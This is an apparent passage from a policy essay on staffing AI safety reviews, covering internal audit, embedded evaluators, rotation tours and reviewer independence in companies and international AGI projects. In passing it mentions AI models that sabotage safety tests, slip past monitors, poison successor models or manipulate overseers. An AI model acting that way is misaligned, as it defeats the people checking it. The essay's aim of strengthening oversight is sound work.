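Jonas Schuett argues for internal audit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. The auditors he proposes would examine whether the company's ways of managing risk work, rather than test models, and would report to the board instead of to senior managers. For example, if a company requires a safety review before it uses a new model internally, the auditors would check a sample of recent models to see whether the reviews took place, who carried them out, and what happened when a reviewer objected. They could also tell the board about problems that executives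 had played down, and employees could bring concerns to the auditors.

Schuett's proposal has the advantage of using an existing profession. But it needs auditors who can recognise a bad safety review, and they would have to know a good deal about AI. If a company borrowed them from its research teams, it would face the problem that corporate audit departments have had with future managers. Having the auditors report to the board might not solve this, since experiments on reporting lines have had mixed results.

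### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all leading AI companies. In September 2026 he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. In November he included them among five principles for legislation. The others are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can take over the work of improving AI, and slower development of the most advanced models.

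Gyges objects to the comparison with banks because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic gives it and can take away. The objection is fair for the voluntary arrangement but weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which could stop a company from expelling an evaluator who finds something embarrassing.

Evaluators may also depend on income from the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that expects a lot of income from one client has a reason to keep that client happy. OpenAI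 says it never makes payment depend on an assessor's results, but an assessor may still worry about whether the company will hire it again.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. A company of Anthropic's size can easily provide desks and computers for a dozen evaluators, but doing so might be a burden for a small competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to companies that train the most powerful models.

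Massachusetts may act before Congress to require independent testing of the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. In July 2026 its Senate added this requirement to an economic development bill. The House version has no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text by early December, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. They have until 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse.

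## Which staffing arrangement would suit AI safety work?

The best arrangement for a large AI developer is probably a permanent core of reviewers, joined by a smaller number of builders on tours of two or three years. Nobody seems to have tried this at an AI company and measured the result, so the argument for it relies on older programmes and on how AI differs from them. A law like the one Massachusetts is considering could require outside testing of companies' models, but employers would still have to decide where reviewers come from and what they do next.

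Suppose a company has built a monitor to catch AI models that sabotage its safety tests. Before employees let a new model work on the company's code, a reviewer must judge whether the monitor is good enough. The reviewer could be a career reviewer, a builder on a temporary tour as a reviewer, or a member of the team that built the monitor.

### Four ways to staff the review

A career reviewer has no monitor of her own to defend and does not expect to join the monitoring team. If she has tested twenty earlier monitors, she will remember how models got past them. The Aerospace Corporation's engineers show that career reviewers can do deep technical work if someone pays for their equipment, which in AI mostly means computing power and access to the models.

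A reviewer is more independent still if a separate organisation employs her. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. An organisation could meet these conditions and still send a reviewer who hopes to join the AI company next year, although the letter also calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

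A career reviewer's knowledge of building models goes out of date. If she last trained a model four years ago, she may test the monitor only against the kinds of sabotage that older models attempted. Ambitious researchers may also avoid a job with no way back to development, which would lower the job's status.

A development engineer on a short tour in safety knows the current methods. If she trained last year's model, she might suspect that the monitoring team had tested only an early version of the new one, because repeating the tests on the final version would have used too much computing power. When she returns to development, she can use what she learned about failed monitors. If the company sends its best researchers on these tours, reviewing may gain some of the status that General Electric's audit staff once had.

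If every reviewer is on a short tour, they will all need another job soon, often from the people whose work they review. Few will have seen a monitor fail, and nobody will remember why the company rejected a similar one four years ago. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had less reliable accounts, probably in part because the auditors were inexperienced.

Under embedded safety, the monitoring team would itself decide whether the monitor was ready. The people who know the monitor best could fix a fault the same afternoon without having to persuade another department. Nobody could treat safety as someone else's responsibility, and there would be no separate safety job for ambitious researchers to avoid. Naval Reactors has made a version of this arrangement work for decades.

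Naval Reactors could do it because it trained its own engineers, kept many of them for most of their careers, and required other sections to agree to each decision. An AI researcher who may join a competitor next year has less reason to care how a monitor performs in five years. A single team can also miss gaps between teams. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether monitors cover every place the company uses the model. A monitor might work perfectly on the systems its builders know about while another team runs the model without it.

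Developers can be responsible for safety without making the final judgment about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which developers make claims about safety and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For instance, the monitoring team might claim that its monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage, and the evaluators would look for attempts it misses.

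If most safety staff were permanent and a minority rotated in from development, each review would have both a career reviewer and an engineer who had recently worked in development. The career reviewer would know how earlier monitors failed and would not need the monitoring team's goodwill. The engineer would know which tests the team was likely to skip. Chambers preferred this mix for internal audit, and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center uses something similar.

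The main danger is that visitors will have more prestige than the permanent staff, who will end up doing the tedious work and deferring to the visitors on important questions. Builders took over NASA's shuttle hazard panel after joining it as advisers. A company could guard against this by having permanent staff lead the reviews and limiting visitors to about a third of the group. Combining permanent staff with visitors also requires a fairly large group. A start-up with four reviewers can hardly run two career tracks and would do better to rely on outside evaluators.

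### How long should a tour last?

This example uses illustrative figures for 60 reviewers, all builders on tours of the same length with evenly spaced start dates. Each needs six months to learn the job. Their knowledge of building stays fresh for 18 months, and the need for another job puts pressure on them in their final year. Six months is a quarter of a two-year tour, so a quarter of the reviewers on two-year tours are still learning at any moment. The shares with fresh knowledge and under job pressure are calculated the same way.

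| | All on 2-year tours | All on 3-year tours | All on 5-year tours | 40 permanent, 20 on 2-year tours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 15 (25%) | 10 (17%) | 6 (10%) | 5 (8%) |
| In their final year | 30 (50%) | 20 (33%) | 12 (20%) | 10 (17%) |
| With fresh building knowledge | 45 (75%) | 30 (50%) | 18 (30%) | 15 (25%) |
| Returning to building each year | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

Two-year tours keep reviewers' knowledge of how to build systems fresh, but half the reviewers are in their final year at any time. Five-year tours reduce the pressure this creates, but most of that knowledge is then out of date.

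Short tours also limit how long each reviewer is trained, up to date and free from pressure about her next job. On a two-year tour, she meets all three conditions only between the sixth and twelfth months. Tours of two and a half years do best by this measure, with 24 of the 60 reviewers meeting all three at any time, compared with 15 for two-year tours, 20 for three-year tours and 12 for five-year tours.

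The last column of the table makes the mixed group look better than it would be, because it counts the 40 permanent staff as fully trained and never about to leave. If each stayed for ten years, four would leave every year, and the whole group would have 7 people still learning and 14 in their final year. Both counts would be similar to those for a group in which everyone served for five years.

The mixed group would still have two advantages. Some of its members would remember reviews from eight or nine years ago, which nobody on a five-year tour could. Most permanent staff who left would not be seeking jobs with teams they had reviewed. The group would also have 15 recent builders to share among its reviews, and its manager could keep the ten visitors in their final year away from teams they hoped to join.

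The drawback is that fewer builders learn to review. Over ten years, 100 people would return to development from the mixed group, compared with 300 if everyone served two-year tours and nobody served twice.

These results depend on the assumptions. If reviewers' building knowledge stayed fresh for only nine months, the shares with fresh knowledge would halve, to 38%, 25% and 15% for the three tour lengths. Pressure from the next job may also begin before the final year, since patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that never hired them. The learning period matters for outside evaluators too. Apollo Research's team will spend only four months inside OpenAI, less than the six months assumed here, though its members already know how to review and mainly have to learn about the company.

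### Rules on pay, return and self-review

The length of a tour probably matters less than who decides what happens to the engineer afterwards. The head of the review group, rather than the head of monitoring, should appraise visiting engineers and set their bonuses. The panel that considers them for promotion should exclude managers whose work they reviewed. It should ask whether their findings held up and what they missed, rather than count their objections, which would encourage trivial ones.

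Self-review is harder to avoid in AI than in valve design, because successive models can share code, data and training methods. A researcher who improved a training method in 2024 may have contributed to every model since. If the company barred her from reviewing any of them, it would lose most of the benefit of her experience. It should record what each person built and bar them from judging only that part. She could then still test whether a model can break into a computer network, but not whether her own method makes models more honest.

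Visitors should also wait before working for a team they reviewed on a tour. Two years seems reasonable in a field that changes so fast, though no study supports a particular figure. AI companies reorganise often, so the ban should cover the manager and the project, even if the team has been renamed. Before a tour starts, the company should guarantee the visitor's next job, under a manager with no stake in her findings.

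Protected pay has to include shares. A visitor should receive the same salary and bonus as a builder of her grade, and new share awards of equal value, but the company could pay those awards in cash during her tour. Before the tour, she could sell some of the shares she already owned, if the company allowed it, and disclose those she kept.

Outside evaluators also need a rule about job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who, partway through his work, is offered a job by the company he is evaluating, at four times his salary plus shares, and decides to write a favourable report. A rule like the federal one on seeking employment would require him to hand over the evaluation before pursuing the offer.

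### Should promotion require a review tour?

If senior jobs required a review tour, ambitious researchers would want to do one, much as engineers at Naval Reactors wanted to run a field office. The executives who approve models would also have once been responsible for finding faults in them.

But people who review only because promotion requires it may do the minimum and avoid making enemies. Some excellent researchers would be poor reviewers, and the company might lose them to a competitor that doesn't require a tour. Also, only ten visitors a year finish their tours in the mixed group of 60. If the company promoted 40 researchers to senior posts each year, giving each of them a two-year tour would require 80 visitors at a time, twice the number of permanent staff.

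A more practical rule would require reviewing experience only for the few posts with authority over training runs, safeguards or releases, and count it in a candidate's favour for other posts. Permanent reviewers should be able to reach grades as senior as those in development without moving there. Otherwise, their job will look like a dead end compared with the careers of engineers who review only temporarily.

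### How AI differs from reactors and rockets

AI changes faster than the technologies in the older cases. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. A nuclear inspector who spends 18 months learning a plant can use most of that knowledge for years. In the same 18 months, an AI company might replace the model, the training method and the monitor. This pace favours a steady supply of reviewers who have recently worked in development. Permanent reviewers should also spend part of their time training models or building test systems, so that they don't rely entirely on visiting engineers.

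However, engineers who have recently built AI do not necessarily understand its dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Awareness has probably grown since the survey, but some builders on tours may have to learn what the dangers are as well as how to look for them.

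Another difference is that employees of AI companies can hold shares in their employer, while a civil servant at Naval Reactors lost no money by delaying a submarine. Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to list its shares, so employees with shares who believed even part of that forecast had a lot to lose from a delay.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and also makes it easier to sell. This overlap helps safety researchers move into development, because they can use the same skills. It may also lead managers to favour safety projects that customers will pay for. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European public AI laboratory, would reserve at least 25% of computing power and staff spending for "foundational" work, such as interpretability,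 because resources might otherwise go to projects with quicker results. A company could protect its reviewers' budget in a similar way, provided managers could not count product work towards the total.

A temporary reviewer who returns to development knowing exactly how the company tests for sabotage may, even without meaning to, train a model that passes the tests but is no safer. Permanent reviewers should therefore keep some tests secret from temporary reviewers, and replace the tests those reviewers do know when they leave.

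AI companies have also had few serious accidents by which to judge reviewers, and one who approves a dangerous model may see no accident for years. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face provide some evidence. Companies can create more evidence by having one team secretly train a model to sabotage tests, then checking which reviewers notice. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that auditors copy Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to demonstrate how the company's own safety methods could fail.

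AI systems now do much of the building and can do some of the reviewing. A builder whose AI agents wrote a monitor may know little about its code, so she would bring less inside knowledge to a review than if she had written it herself. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but a company that uses its current model to review the next one faces something like self-review, because both models may have the same faults. Apollo Research also warns that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. The company could use another developer's model for some of the checks and have people choose the tests and examine a sample of the results.

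Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that senior employees take turns, one at a time, being on duty to carry out any request to halt a training run. Whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate people. No older programme needed this form of rotation, and reactor inspectors, for example, face no risk of being manipulated by the reactor.

### Careers in a single AI project

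Some proposals would have one organisation develop the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a consortium of governments be the only institution in the world allowed to do so. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. *Taking control* (2023) describes how the consortium would hire talented researchers from around the world to work in closed facilities with security clearances.

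A reviewer in such a project could not leave for a competitor, so she would have less reason than the SEC's lawyers or Moody's analysts to impress other employers. The managers she reviews might control nearly every good job in her field, and secrecy rules could prevent her from describing her best work to outsiders.

A single project would also have advantages, since its reviewers would probably have no company shares or competitors' job offers to influence them. Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes a project under the US government, notes that its leaders could set one threshold for halting development without fearing that a less careful company would overtake them. Fear of a rival country could still push them to take risks.

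Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would split the reviewing between two teams. An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether its methods worked. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step, such as using a new model internally. In 1983 the National Research Council urged US agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staff, because separation could inhibit communication. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate staff, who could share information with the safety researchers at weekly meetings.

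The plan would also create a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of larger models. An employee who objected to a decision could take the dispute to a small panel, ideally of people outside their chain of command. A representative could speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous. Anonymity might not be possible in a speciality with only six people, where colleagues could guess who had complained.

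Finding the reviewers would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that few people have both AI and audit skills, and suggests recruiting from METR, CAISI and risk management in other dangerous industries. But the project might by then employ most of the people who had worked at AI companies. Independent specialists could fill the first audit team, but their successors might have to come from the project's own builders. Rules on return and self-review would then matter even more than in a company, and someone other than the project's director would have to enforce them.

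CFG's European laboratory would have two advisory boards reporting to the member states' representatives. Members of one, the Mission Alignment Board, would leave at different times and propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval. This would preserve knowledge but could let a small circle keep choosing people who agree with it.

The plan also creates a risk of self-review. Panels of outside experts would spend three months helping each research programme's director improve a proposal, then recommend whether to approve it, and later evaluate the programme. A panel that had helped design a programme might be slow to admit that the programme was failing. A second panel that had no part in the design could do the later evaluations.

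Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests contracting development out to one or more companies. With at least two, reviewers would again have a choice of employers, and builders at one company could review the other's work, as nuclear power companies do for each other. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone, so reviewers from smaller countries might want protection from American managers as well as from the companies.

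Member states could provide some of that protection by seconding reviewers. A researcher on loan from a Canadian government institute could write a harsh report knowing that the institute had to take her back. But she would depend on her government for her next promotion, and it might want the project to move faster or hope to win work for its own companies. Teams of reviewers from several countries would make it harder for any one government to influence a finding.

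There should be enough candidates. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) report in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they hope a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly argues that a joint safety research project could use its international stature, computing power and access to models to attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. If so, reviewing there might have high status from the start, although the same researchers might prefer to build models if the project did that too.

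A joint safety project could also take researchers away from the companies that need them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that such a project might discourage leading companies from doing their own safety research, and suggests offering the companies' safety researchers dual appointments or advisory posts. Dual appointments would keep expertise in both the project and the companies, but they would be a poor choice for reviewers, because someone employed by a company should not judge that company's models.

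An international project could adapt the mixed design by putting its permanent reviewers in a separate inspectorate with its own budget. Member states would lend the inspectorate the rotating minority, and each state would guarantee its reviewers a job back home at the same pay. No country should supply all the specialists in a field such as biological weapons, because a diplomatic quarrel could suddenly end their secondments. Forethought lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats other countries could use to bargain with the United States.
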